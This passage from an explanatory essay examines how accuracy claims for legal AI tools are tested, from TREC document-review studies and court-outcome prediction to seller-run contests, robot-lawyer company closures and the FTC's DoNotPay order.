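| Fantasy football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
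| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The difference in average precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. On two requests, the human reviewers had slightly higher recall. The clearest gain was in labour, because the two teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection per request. Waterloo spent about 118 hours on four requests.

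Grossman and Cormack also looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They judged 65% of the rejections to be plain mistakes and only 4% to be cases on which informed people might disagree. One reviewer had rejected an email about shredding even though the request asked for documents about shredding. Human review, the old standard of comparison, was therefore much less reliable than lawyers had assumed.

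The study has important limits. Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams they thought most likely to beat manual review, so their results show what the best methods could do rather than what a typical product did. Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry, and both he and Grossman helped coordinate the Legal Track. Sellers often used the Enron emails in product demonstrations, so some participants may already have known the material. However, NIST's track scored all teams by a common procedure, and the teams did not make the final decisions about which documents were relevant. The evidence supports the limited claim in the article's title, that technology-assisted review "can be" better.

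Later rounds reduced the human share of the work. In 2011, according to NIST's *Overview*, teams ranked 685,592 documents after asking for the correct label on at most 1,000 documents per request. A successor contest aimed for recall as close to 100% as practicable (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest 2017, *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*). A fully automatic method for choosing which documents to review scored 0.71, against 0.67 and 0.51 for two efforts in which people helped to choose. Each score is the value at which precision and recall are equal, so even the best method was well short of complete at that point. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, also by Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, later examined whether chance and inconsistent procedures had affected the comparison.

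### How judges read the evidence

Lawyers usually count *Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) as the first US decision to approve technology-assisted review. *Selected Court Citations*, by Grossman and Cormack, reproduces an extract in which Judge Andrew Peck asks for higher recall and precision than another method would give, but not perfection, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case.

Other judges claimed more than the research showed. In a 2014 ruling, a Nevada judge wrote that studies showed the technology was "far more accurate" than human review or keyword searches, and cited the 2011 article, which had found no significant difference in average recall. Judge Denise Cote of New York read the same article more carefully that year, writing that the software had the better record but that both methods fell well short of finding everything.

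An Irish court accidentally made the evidence look stronger than it was by treating one article as two studies. Its judgment described the Grossman and Cormack study and then "a further study" from the 2009 conference, with average recall of 59.3% for manual review and 76.7% for assisted review. Those averages come from Grossman and Cormack's own article. An English court quoted the passage when it approved the technology, and an Australian court also quoted the Irish judgment.

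### Checking the discarded documents

Lawyers can test the result of a search in a particular case, so the court does not have to decide whether the technology works in general. Suppose a review of a company's files finds 4,000 relevant documents and discards 100,000 others. A lawyer reads a random 1,500 of the discarded documents and finds 15 relevant ones, or 1%. That suggests about 1,000 relevant documents remain among the discards. The review therefore found an estimated 4,000 of 5,000 relevant documents, a recall of 80%.

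Another random sample would probably contain a few more or fewer than 15 relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for the share of relevant documents among the discards runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%, or 560 to 1,640 missed documents. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 71% to 88%. If the lawyers had promised at least 75%, this sample would not be enough to show that they had achieved it. A sample four times as large, with 60 relevant documents in 6,000, would narrow the range to roughly 76% to 84%.

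A sample with no relevant documents can also mislead. Blair and Maron took a random sample of the whole BART collection as a control, and it contained no relevant documents that the searches had missed, even though their targeted samples contained many. Suppose a search finds 40 relevant documents, and a random sample of 1,500 from the 40,000 it did not retrieve contains none. Those 40,000 could still include about 80 relevant documents, which would make recall only 33%. When relevant documents are rare, lawyers need larger samples or targeted ones like Blair and Maron's.

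The calculation also assumes that the person reading the sample makes no mistakes. If that person recognised only two-thirds of the relevant documents in it, about 1,500 would be missing instead of 1,000, and recall would be about 73%. The sample has to cover everything the lawyers set aside, including documents that a keyword filter removed before the main review began. Because recall counts every document equally, someone should also check the missed documents for any that are vital.

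Even so, a claim of "about 80% recall, with a range of 71–88%, from a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents" is far better than an assurance that the search was thorough. It states the task, the level of performance and the evidence, and the other side can ask for a second person to read the same sample. That would take about nine hours at 22 seconds per document, the average pace in the first stage of Waterloo's work.

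Judge Shira Scheindlin made a similar point in 2012 about the FBI's manual search of its records. She wrote that a few verification tests would have given the court "significantly more confidence" in the result. Such tests work the same way whether paralegals, a classifier or a language model sorted the documents, because they measure what the search missed.

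## Accuracy figures from court-prediction studies and seller-run contests

A forecast of a court decision looks easier to check than a document search, because the court eventually announces the answer and a tester can count the correct forecasts. Since 2016, researchers and companies have published such counts as a single percentage, such as 79% for a European court and 86.6% for a British complaints service. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know what the program had read before it answered. It also helps to know what score someone could have got by giving the same answer every time.

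### Reading judgments to predict judgments

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues trained a program to tell violations from non-violations in 584 of the court's cases. The cases concerned torture and degrading treatment, the right to a fair trial, and respect for private and family life. Each of these three groups had equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so random guessing would be right half the time.

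The program counted how often each case used the 2,000 most common words and short phrases, and grouped phrases that appeared in similar cases into 30 topics. A classifier then gave each phrase or topic a weight for or against a violation. The researchers trained it on nine-tenths of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every case had been tested. With the best combination of inputs, the classifier was right 79% of the time on average, ranging from 75% for torture cases to 84% for fair-trial cases.

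The researchers wanted to use the papers that applicants and governments file before a decision, but had no access to them. They instead used the Court's published judgments without the part that announces the outcome. The most informative remaining section, on the circumstances of the case, gave about 76% accuracy by itself. But the Court writes that section too, and publishes it with the decision.

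If a prisoner complains about an overcrowded cell, judges who have found a violation have reason to describe the cell's size and the number of inmates in detail, while judges who have found none may write more about the prison's medical care. A program can learn that difference in emphasis, but the prisoner's lawyer could not have seen it when deciding whether to apply. Computer scientists call this leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the answer.

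Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court might word the facts to fit the outcome it preferred. They argued that this was unlikely to matter much, because the Court usually takes its facts from national courts, has to appear neutral, and describes events that the parties seldom dispute. These are fair reasons to expect a small effect, but only a test on the original applications could measure it. The researchers also did not require the training cases to be older than the test cases, so they did not test whether the models could forecast later decisions from earlier ones. The body of the article calls the judgments a "crude" stand-in for applications, but the less cautious abstract states that the models "can predict the court's decisions with a strong accuracy".

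Many later studies had a more obvious leak. Kapoor and colleagues describe a review by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 (7%) did. Many of the others gave the program the text of the final judgment, which included the verdict it was supposed to predict. The few programs that made real predictions were much less accurate, so an unusually high score in this field is a good reason to check the inputs.

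### When most cases fail

A test with equal numbers of violations and non-violations is easy to score, but a lawyer's real cases rarely split evenly. In 2015 the European Court issued 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications, roughly 94 for each judgment. Aletras and colleagues could not study the rejected applications because the Court does not publish them.

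Suppose a program is right 79% of the time about cases that succeed and 79% of the time about cases that fail. In a test with 500 of each, it predicts success for 395 cases that succeed and 105 that fail, so 79% of its success predictions are correct. Now suppose a law firm gives it 1,000 cases of which only 100 will succeed. The program picks out 79 of those, but it also predicts success for 21% of the 900 failures, which is 189 cases. The share of its success predictions that are correct is

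79 / (79 + 189) = 0.295, or about 30%.

A client who sued whenever the program predicted success would lose about 70% of the time. Always predicting failure would be right in 90% of cases, compared with 79% for the program.

The program could still help the Court decide which applications to examine first, as Aletras and colleagues suggested. The 268 cases in which it predicts success include 79 of the 100 real successes, so a clerk who read those files first would reach most of the strong cases early. But a client deciding whether to pay for a lawsuit needs to know how often a predicted success is real, which is about 30% of the time here, and a balanced test does not measure that.

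### Forecasts made before the decision

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, used a program to forecast whether the US Supreme Court would reverse the decision under review. The program used a research database rather than judgment texts. The database lists the parties, the issue, the lower court and the political direction of the lower court's decision. The program also used each justice's past record, such as how often the justice had voted to reverse. For each yearly term, it learned only from earlier terms. For the terms from 1816 to 2015, it correctly predicted 70.2% of some 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 individual votes.

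Those figures mean little without a simple rule for comparison. Lawyers who follow the Court often assume that it will reverse, and it did in 63% of cases over the most recent 35 terms. But reversals were less common for most of the Court's history, so Katz and colleagues compared their program with a rule that always predicts the more frequent outcome of the previous ten terms. That rule was right in 67.5% of cases and on 66.2% of votes. The program did better by 2.7 percentage points on cases and 5.7 on votes.

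The researchers picked the ten-term window with hindsight, which favoured the simple rule and made the test harder for the program. The program's lead was too consistent to be luck, but its performance against the simple rules fell under Chief Justice John Roberts, the period of most interest to anyone with a case before the Court. One of its inputs, the time since the oral argument, keeps changing until the day of the decision. Using it is fair in a forecast made on the eve of a ruling, but doesn't help a client who is still deciding whether to appeal.

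For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), Lera, Firouzi and colleagues collected 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 ordinary civil cases in state and federal courts across 12 US states. After every filing, their program estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. Its input excluded the document that recorded the outcome and anything filed on or after that document's date. The researchers trained the program on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%.

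The program was right for 61% of filings, while always guessing a settlement would have been right for 45%. A simpler version that used basic information, such as the court, the area of law and the type of party, reached 58%. Adding the text of the filings, the results of similar past cases, and the records of the judges and law firms raised accuracy by three percentage points.

The program's most confident forecasts were much more accurate than its average. When it gave a plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, it was right 97% of the time, and its equally confident forecasts of a loss were right 95% of the time. But it was that confident about only one document in twenty. Some of these may come from lawsuits that nobody seriously contested, since a defendant who is almost certain to lose may not respond at all. A seller could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy based on this study, but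 a buyer would get that accuracy only for a small and perhaps obvious group of cases.

The extra information helped mostly in cases that were already fairly clear, and not at all in the most uncertain ones. After the researchers adjusted for case length, the forecasts did not become more confident as more filings were added. Lera and colleagues regard 61% as a lower limit because parties know things that never reach the court file. Their outcome labels are also imperfect, since a settlement recorded only as a dismissal counts as a loss for the plaintiff. Even so, the study shows what a litigant could have known far better than tests on published judgments do.

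### Three contests between software and lawyers

Companies with a product to sell usually compared it with people. In January 2017 Blue Hill Research, a technology research firm, published *ROSS Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence in Legal Research*, a test of ROSS Intelligence's research tool. ROSS commissioned the study, according to the legal technology blog LawSites. Sixteen legal researchers, in four groups of four, answered seven questions about US bankruptcy law. One group could use only keyword search on Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two dominant research services, and another only plain-language search on those services. The other two groups had ROSS as well as one of these methods. The groups with ROSS averaged about 37 minutes of research per question, compared with 52 for keyword search alone and 47 for plain-language search alone.

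In October 2017 a start-up called CaseCrunch, founded by Cambridge law students, challenged London's commercial lawyers to compete with its program, CaseCruncher Alpha. The contestants predicted how the Financial Ombudsman Service, which rules on disputes between British consumers and financial firms, had decided complaints about mis-sold payment protection insurance. Legal IT Insider's *‘Machine beats man’ in CaseCrunch lawyer challenge* reports that the program was right on 20,174 of 23,291 complaints, or 86.6%, and the lawyers in 483 of 775 predictions, or 62.3%.

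The contract-review company LawGeex announced its own contest in February 2018. Twenty US-trained lawyers and the company's software looked for legal problems in five non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which businesses promise to keep each other's information confidential. Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reports an average accuracy of 94% for the software and 85% for the lawyers. The lawyers took 92 minutes on average and the software 26 seconds, according to the Law Gazette.

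| | ROSS | CaseCruncher | LawGeex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task | Blue Hill, following the "ideal use case" that ROSS had identified | CaseCrunch | LawGeex |
| Source of the answer key | Cases that the participants themselves cited | The ombudsman's past decisions | Model answers by senior academic lawyers |
| Who paid for or ran the contest | ROSS paid Blue Hill | CaseCrunch ran it, with sponsors | LawGeex ran it |
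| How the company or press put the result | ROSS "outperforms Westlaw and LexisNexis" | "AI Beats Human Lawyers" | AI "has overtaken lawyers for the first time" |

The seller paid for or ran each of these tests, so none was independent. The numbers may still be right, but the seller also had a say in the task, and the choice of opponents and answer key could favor its product.

### Opponents without the right experience

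CaseCrunch's opponents included partners at leading firms, but few of them worked on insurance complaints. The ABA Journal mentioned this lack of expertise in its headline, *Artificial intelligence software outperforms lawyers (without subject matter expertise) in matchup*. Ralph Cox, a patent litigator who attended the announcement, thought the program had an unfair advantage because it had the whole database and the lawyers had little time to learn the subject.

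The founders replied that they had worried about this too. They chose a subject that most lawyers could pick up quickly, gave the contestants links to the regulator's rules, and let them use any resource they liked for a week. Ludwig Bull, the managing director, said that access to so much data was an advantage "the machine will always have". Their reply is reasonable if the alternative to the software is a commercial lawyer who has never handled such a complaint. But a bank or a claims firm would more likely give the work to staff who see these complaints every day, and the contest did not include such staff.

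Blue Hill chose people who were new to bankruptcy law and to the search tool they had to use. David Houlihan, who wrote the report, told LawSites that he wanted to keep expert users from having an advantage and to see how a newcomer would manage. He expected different results with more experienced users.

A bigger problem was that the researchers with ROSS had two tools and the others had one. No group combined keyword search with plain-language search, so the study cannot separate the benefit of ROSS from the benefit of any second tool. Houlihan agreed that this was a limitation. He had planned a ROSS-only group but dropped it before the study began, partly to keep the project small and partly because ROSS covered too few areas of law to replace the older services. Blue Hill recorded how much each person relied on ROSS but did not publish the figures. With four people in a group, one unusually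 fast researcher could also have changed the average noticeably.

LawGeex chose stronger opponents, lawyers with years of experience in contract work. TOP500, a technology site, reported that their scores ranged from 67% to 94%, and that the best lawyer equalled the software, but Legal Futures reported that the best lawyers did better than the software. On either account, a company that already employed a very good contract lawyer would have gained speed from the software but no accuracy.

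### What counted as a right answer

Blue Hill counted a court decision as relevant if at least one participant cited it in an answer. The answer key therefore came from 16 people with little knowledge of bankruptcy law. If none of them cited an important case, the study could not count it as missed. Blair had warned that weak checks like this inflate recall.

By this measure, the first 20 results from ROSS contained 55.8% of the relevant cases on average, compared with 52.4% for plain-language search and less than a third for keyword search. The lead over plain-language search was small, but ROSS did better at putting the most useful cases near the top, which could well save time. Participants who had ROSS were confident that it had returned every case they needed, rating their agreement with that statement at 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5 on average. They could run several searches and had a second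 tool, so the 55.8% figure doesn't prove them wrong. But the BART lawyers had been just as sure, and nobody checked these searches for missing cases.

Blue Hill also collected the participants' written answers, but its report includes no grades for them. The study measured how long participants took to reach an answer that satisfied them. They could have taken less time because the tool was better or because they stopped looking sooner.

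CaseCrunch had a firmer answer key, because the ombudsman had already decided every complaint, but its inputs were a problem. According to the company's method note, reproduced in Artificial Lawyer's *AI Beats Human Lawyers in CaseCrunch Prediction Showdown + DATA UPDATES* (2017), the facts came from the published decisions, without names and dates. As in the human rights study, the body that made the decision had also written the text. The lawyers read the same kind of summary, but the program could learn from many examples how the ombudsman tended to describe complaints that would succeed. Felix Steffek, a Cambridge law lecturer and the contest's legal judge, considered the summaries a reasonable basis for a prediction at an early stage of a case.

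The note does not give the share of complaints that the ombudsman upheld. The program's 86.6% accuracy would be impressive if the ombudsman had upheld half of them, but only modestly better than always predicting rejection if it had rejected 80%. CaseCrunch thought its program had won because it better understood the importance of "non-legal factors", and one such factor may have been how often complaints succeed.

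It is also unclear which cases the program learned from. Legal IT Insider gives 23,291 as both the number of complaints the ombudsman supplied and the number the program made predictions on. The company may have trained the program on one part of the data and tested it on another, in rotation, as Aletras and colleagues did. CaseCrunch called its figure "validation accuracy". In machine learning that usually means accuracy on cases held back from training, but developers often use those cases to adjust a program, which makes the score too high. The University of Cambridge (2017) reported that the lawyers and the program received the same scenarios, yet the lawyers made only 775 predictions. A better contest would have scored both on the same set of complaints that the ombudsman had not yet decided.

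LawGeex had the best answer key of the three for a task that needs legal judgment, because lawyers outside the company wrote it. The company's description, which Best Practice AI quotes, adds that an independent consultant and lawyer oversaw the research. The "accuracy" figure needs some explanation. According to Prism Legal, it was an F-measure, for which the usual formula is

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

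A score of 94% could mean that a program found every problem but about 11% of its warnings were false alarms, or that it raised no false alarms but missed about 11% of the problems. A buyer would need the two figures separately, because a false alarm takes a lawyer a few minutes to dismiss, while a missed problem could leave a company bound by a term it never wanted. The contest also used only five agreements, and the software might have done worse on contracts with unusual wording. It had trained on tens of thousands of contracts beforehand.

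### From the result to the headline

LawGeex's software scored higher than the average of 20 lawyers at finding problems in five confidentiality agreements. In its press release, *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (2018), the company announced that AI had overtaken lawyers in "accurately spotting risks in everyday business contracts", a category far broader than confidentiality agreements. In another version, quoted in Adams Drafting's *Automated Review of Contracts*, AI had overtaken "top lawyers". By November, the World Economic Forum had presented the result under the title *This AI outperformed 20 corporate lawyers at legal work* (2018), although at least one of the 20 had equalled or beaten the software.

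LawSites opened its report on the Blue Hill study by stating that ROSS outperformed Westlaw and LexisNexis and was virtually certain to repay its cost. Houlihan said a few days later that he had never intended to compare ROSS with either product, and had mixed the two within each group to avoid that. LawSites did give readers enough information to correct its opening sentence, adding that ROSS had paid for the study, that nobody had used ROSS alone, and that ROSS had first built the tool for bankruptcy law.

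The CaseCrunch founders billed their contest as "the first event in history to directly pit machines against lawyers", according to Premonition, a litigation-analytics company whose UK director was the contest's technical judge. It was not the first, since Katz and colleagues describe an earlier model for the Supreme Court's 2002–03 term that had matched or beaten a number of legal experts. The BBC ran an article under the headline "The robot lawyers are here - and they're winning", but the article was partly a joke and called predictions about lost jobs "somewhat overhyped".

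### The sellers' defence

Most of the objections to these two contests rest on details that the organisers disclosed themselves. Blue Hill published its rule for relevance and the make-up of its groups, and Houlihan answered hostile questions in public. CaseCrunch released its method note three days after announcing the result.

There was also no obvious neutral tester. NIST's contests did not cover bankruptcy research, insurance complaints or confidentiality agreements. A small company might have waited years for an independent test, and its customers would have had only its word in the meantime. LawSites argued that Blue Hill was a respected firm and that ROSS's payment should not detract from the findings. The payment matters less than the study's design, since a second tool could have given the ROSS groups the same advantage no matter who paid.

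Blue Hill and CaseCrunch also qualified their conclusions. Blue Hill wrote that its findings did not show a "dramatic transformation" in how legal organisations use technology, and called ROSS a significant step in the evolution of research tools. CaseCrunch wrote that its results did not mean machines were generally better than lawyers at predicting outcomes.

But both also made much larger claims in the same documents. CaseCrunch said that systems like its own could solve legal bottlenecks "permanently and reliably", after a single contest on one type of complaint. The first page of Blue Hill's report advertised a return on investment of 176.4% to 544.5%. That range assumes that a firm turns a quarter of the unpaid research time it saves into work for which clients pay $320 an hour, and that a typical associate saves time all year at the same rate as eight newcomers to bankruptcy law.

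Better evidence would have taken little extra work. Four more researchers, using both keyword and plain-language search, would have shown whether adding ROSS helped more than adding another second search tool. CaseCrunch could have answered the question about base rates by publishing the percentage of complaints that the ombudsman upheld.

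## Robot lawyer companies, their closures and a regulator's order

Two of the three companies behind those contests did not last. ROSS Intelligence shut down in January 2021, and by late 2023 LawGeex had sold its large corporate clients to two competitors. A closure is evidence about a capability claim only if the software's performance helped cause it. A company closes when it runs out of money, which can happen even if its software works. A company with poor software can also stay in business for years if its customers cannot tell good legal work from bad.

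### ROSS and the Westlaw lawsuit

ROSS began in 2014 as a student entry in a University of Toronto contest to find uses for Watson, IBM's question-answering computer. According to LawSites, the prototype's win led to a front-page story in *The Globe and Mail* that presented it as a future junior associate at Toronto law firms, and headlines about robot lawyers followed. Investors put in $4.3 million in 2015 and another $8.7 million in 2017. The law librarian's blog Dewey B Strategic later referred to "bold promises to replace Lexis and Westlaw".

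The product was much more modest than a robot lawyer. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, described it as a search engine that took a question in plain English and returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions. It wrote no text of its own, so it could not invent cases as later chatbots did. It could still return a passage that didn't answer the question or miss the one that did, and a user would have noticed the first mistake far more easily.

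To teach its program which passages answer a legal question, ROSS hired LegalEase Solutions, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, in which editors at Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner, summarise the points of law in a decision. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so ROSS trained its program partly on the work of editors at the service it hoped to replace.

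Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence for copyright infringement in May 2020. On December 11, ROSS's founders said they would switch the service off at the end of January. ROSS's *Announcement* (2020) says that the lawsuit had prevented the company from raising more money and that its bank account was running out. The case continued without the product because ROSS had insurance for its legal costs. A district court found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that ruling, holding that copyright protects the headnotes and that ROSS's copying was not "fair use", an exception that allows some copying without permission.

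The appeal was about whether ROSS had the right to use its training material, and the court did not have to decide how well the product worked. Montgomery-Reeves noted that some law firms had switched from Westlaw to ROSS. That shows demand for ROSS, but those firms were no better able than the BART lawyers to know what their searches had missed, and the Blue Hill study had not checked this.

The founders had an interest in blaming Thomson Reuters, and a company with enough paying customers would not have needed another round of funding. Their announcement gives no figures for customers or revenue, so it is hard to tell how long ROSS would have lasted without the lawsuit. The claim of a "Super Intelligent Attorney" remains untested after the closure.

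### Companies that needed lawyers as well as software

Atrium, which opened in 2017, combined a law firm with a technology company and promised to "revolutionize legal services". It hoped automation would let it charge less than traditional firms. LawSites' *The Five Most Momentous Legal Tech Fails* (2024) recounts that Atrium raised $75 million, helped by the reputation of its founder, Justin Kan, who had sold the video-streaming site Twitch to Amazon for $970 million.

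In January 2020 Atrium laid off some of its own lawyers and planned to rely more on contract lawyers. The technology business closed soon afterwards, while the law firm continued as a small practice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Atrium Law to Continue as Small Firm After Tech Business Closes*. Kan wrote only that "things didn't work out as planned" and did not say whether the software saved too little of the lawyers' time or cost too much to build. A very similar company, Clearspire, had opened in 2010 and closed four years later, which suggests that combining a law firm with a technology business was hard to do profitably.

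Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex* (2022) reports that LawGeex at first hoped its software would do nearly all the work of contract review. Large clients wanted more certainty, so the company hired people to check the results. This made growth more expensive, because software can serve more clients at little extra cost, but checking every contract by hand requires more staff as the business grows.

In September 2022 LawGeex split in two. The original business kept its human checkers and large clients, while a new one, Superlegal, offered smaller companies a quicker and cheaper review. The chief executive, Noory Bechor, said the original business was profitable but expected about a third of the staff to leave. The following year LawGeex sold its large clients to Robin AI and LegalSifter, which also reviewed contracts. LegalSifter (2023) announced that its share included dozens of companies.

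None of this disproves LawGeex's 94% score on five confidentiality agreements, but the clients were deciding whether to rely on the software for their own contracts. Even a program that beats the average lawyer makes some mistakes, and a client with a lot at stake may reasonably pay someone to check for them. Anyone who concluded from the contest that software could replace contract lawyers would have been wrong about LawGeex's own business.

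Robin AI also sold software together with the services of legal staff, and built its product on Anthropic's language models. It had raised at least $61.5 million by late 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Brings Former Robin AI Legal Tech Employees Into Fold* (2026). But BusinessCloud reported losses of £12 million on annual revenue of £8 million, and in 2025 the company failed to raise more money. In December, the legal services firm Scissero took over about 70 of its service staff, and by mid-January Microsoft had hired at least 18 former employees, including engineers. Artificial Lawyer's *The Scissero-Robin AI Deal + Mathias Strasser Interview* (2025) attributed the failed funding round mainly to weak revenue. Legal IT Insider's *Robin AI listed for distressed sale* suggested that the company had grown too fast trying to keep up with its rivals Harvey and Legora.

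| Company | How it ended | Most likely main cause | Evidence about the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSS | Closed in January 2021 | Litigation, which cut off funding | Some firms switched to it from Westlaw |
| Atrium | Technology business closed in 2020 | Business model | The founder's statement gave no details |
| LawGeex | Split in 2022 and sold its large clients in 2023 | Business model, strained by the limits of the technology | Large clients wanted people to check its work |
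| Robin AI | Broken up from December 2025 | Funding, after heavy losses | Reports of the sale focused on money and growth |

Of the four companies, LawGeex is the only one where the software's limits clearly contributed to the outcome, though its original business was making money in 2022, according to its chief executive.

### What DoNotPay sold

DoNotPay stayed in business while advertising abilities that, according to the FTC, it had never tested. Joshua Browder founded the company in 2015 to help people fight traffic tickets, and later added many other services. Subscribers paid about $36 every two months for what the company called a robot lawyer, which it said would sue anyone "at the press of a button" and write "ironclad" letters demanding payment. Browder said the company's goals included replacing "the $200-billion-dollar legal industry with artificial intelligence".

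In January 2023 Browder offered $1 million to anyone with a case before the US Supreme Court who would wear earphones and argue it by repeating exactly what the software said. The Court does not allow electronic devices in its courtroom, and no such argument took place, so the offer attracted a lot of attention without testing the software.

The FTC complaint describes how one of the real features worked. A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault chose "Sue Now", and the chatbot asked for a short phrase describing the incident. It then invited further questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply about account settings whatever the subscriber typed. Finally, it produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court judgment could be costly. A lawyer would have asked when the assault happened, because a claim can fail if it is filed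 too late.

Another feature supposedly checked a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address. According to the complaint, it could not do this. DoNotPay's website also displayed a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that called the robot lawyer's abilities "astonishingly similar" to those of human lawyers. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper hosted for young people.

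The complaint's most important allegation is that DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features performed like a human lawyer. It also alleges that employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice those features produced, and that the company had not hired any lawyers to do so. Testing would not have been difficult, since a few lawyers could have read a sample of the letters.

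An earlier attempt to change the advertising had failed. The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, began investigating DoNotPay in November 2021. Two months later Browder promised to stop calling the service the world's first robot lawyer. In June 2023 the company told the bar that it had removed the phrase from its website and social media. The FTC still found the phrase on TikTok that August and in two app stores in November.

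### Evidence before the claim

US advertisers must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it, under a policy statement that the FTC attached to a 1984 decision. This is because a factual claim about a product implies that the seller has grounds for it, and customers would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none. A seller without evidence therefore breaks the law even if nobody proves the claim false.

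How much evidence the seller needs depends on the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing it and what experts consider reasonable. A seller who advertises that "tests prove" a claim must have those tests. DoNotPay also offered to make passport photos, and a promise about those would need less evidence than a promise about a document someone will rely on in court.

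The rule also covers implied claims, so a company can't avoid it by using a vague slogan. The FTC took DoNotPay's advertising as a whole to mean that the service worked like a human lawyer, applying the law to each subscriber's situation.

Suppose a company advertises in January that its program drafts demand letters as well as a lawyer. In June it runs its first test, and a panel of lawyers agrees. The advertisement still broke the rule when it appeared, because the company had not yet tested the claim. The FTC may decide that a true claim is not worth pursuing, or write a narrower order, but the later evidence does not remove the company's liability.

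The FTC used both of its possible charges in its complaint against DoNotPay. It alleged that the company made false claims about its website checker and falsely said that a standard subscription included certain unavailable features. It alleged that the main claim, that the service worked like a lawyer, was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The FTC could bring that charge without first measuring how good the letters were.

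### The order and what it cost

The FTC order of January 14, 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to email everyone who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement. It also barred the company from claiming its service works like a human lawyer, or like any other professional, without "competent and reliable evidence". That means tests or other research that qualified people carried out objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate. The order lasts 20 years.

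The order does not require an independent test. DoNotPay may pay for and run the research itself, and does not have to publish it. But the order does address a common problem with sellers' tests, that unfavourable results tend to disappear. For five years after it last makes a claim, DoNotPay must keep the evidence it relied on and any tests or complaints that cast doubt on the claim, and the FTC can ask to see these records.

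DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the charges, and no court ruled on them. A spokesperson said the complaint concerned "a few hundred customers some years ago (out of millions of people)" and services the company had long since dropped, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. In a separate lawsuit, which DoNotPay agreed to settle in June 2024, a customer complained of "poorly or inaccurately drafted" documents. These complaints are evidence that some of the output was bad, but they don't show how often.

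The $193,000 penalty was small for DoNotPay, which press reports in 2021 valued at about $210 million, more than a thousand times as much. It was larger relative to what customers paid. At $36 for two months, it equals about 5,400 subscription payments. If 400 customers had used the disputed services, it would come to about $480 each, or more than two years' subscription. A company that expected such a penalty could easily decide that the publicity was worth it, so the limits on future advertising probably matter more than the payment.

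The order also came late for customers. DoNotPay had 180 days to send the emails, so someone who subscribed in early 2021 might have waited more than four years to learn of the FTC's doubts.

The commissioners took care not to defend lawyers' prices. In a statement published with the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Melissa Holyoak and Lina Khan, then the chair, hoped that AI would make many services cheaper. Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman, objected to the untrue advertising but doubted that the public would benefit from aggressive enforcement of "lawyers' monopoly on legal services" if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice.

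### AI claims at the FTC since 2025

In July 2025, after a change of government, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation." That December the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate customer reviews. The order had banned Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews.

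The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says that the complaint against Rytr showed only that customers might use the tool to deceive people. The complaint did not allege that Rytr had created deceptive marketing itself or knew that its customers were breaking the law. The order contrasts Rytr with companies that deceive consumers about what their own AI can do, and cites DoNotPay as an example of the cases the agency will keep bringing. The FTC's current leadership has therefore endorsed the DoNotPay order, although it has been unusually willing to undo old orders. *No More Rytr's Block*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, counted more reopened orders in 2025 than in any earlier year.

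*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes several later cases, none of which involves legal software. One company, Workado, sold a program meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised that the program was developed using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the model had mainly learned to classify academic writing, so the accuracy claims did not hold for the ordinary texts that customers wanted to check. LawGeex had similarly overstated what its contest result showed in its publicity.

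A cruder case involved "Active Listening", a service that supposedly chose advertisements by analysing conversations picked up by people's phones and other devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the sellers were reselling email lists at a large markup. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000 under orders that the FTC (2026) finalised in August. In DiResta's account, the largest sums came from cases in which sellers had promised customers an income, including an $18 million judgment against the company Air AI.

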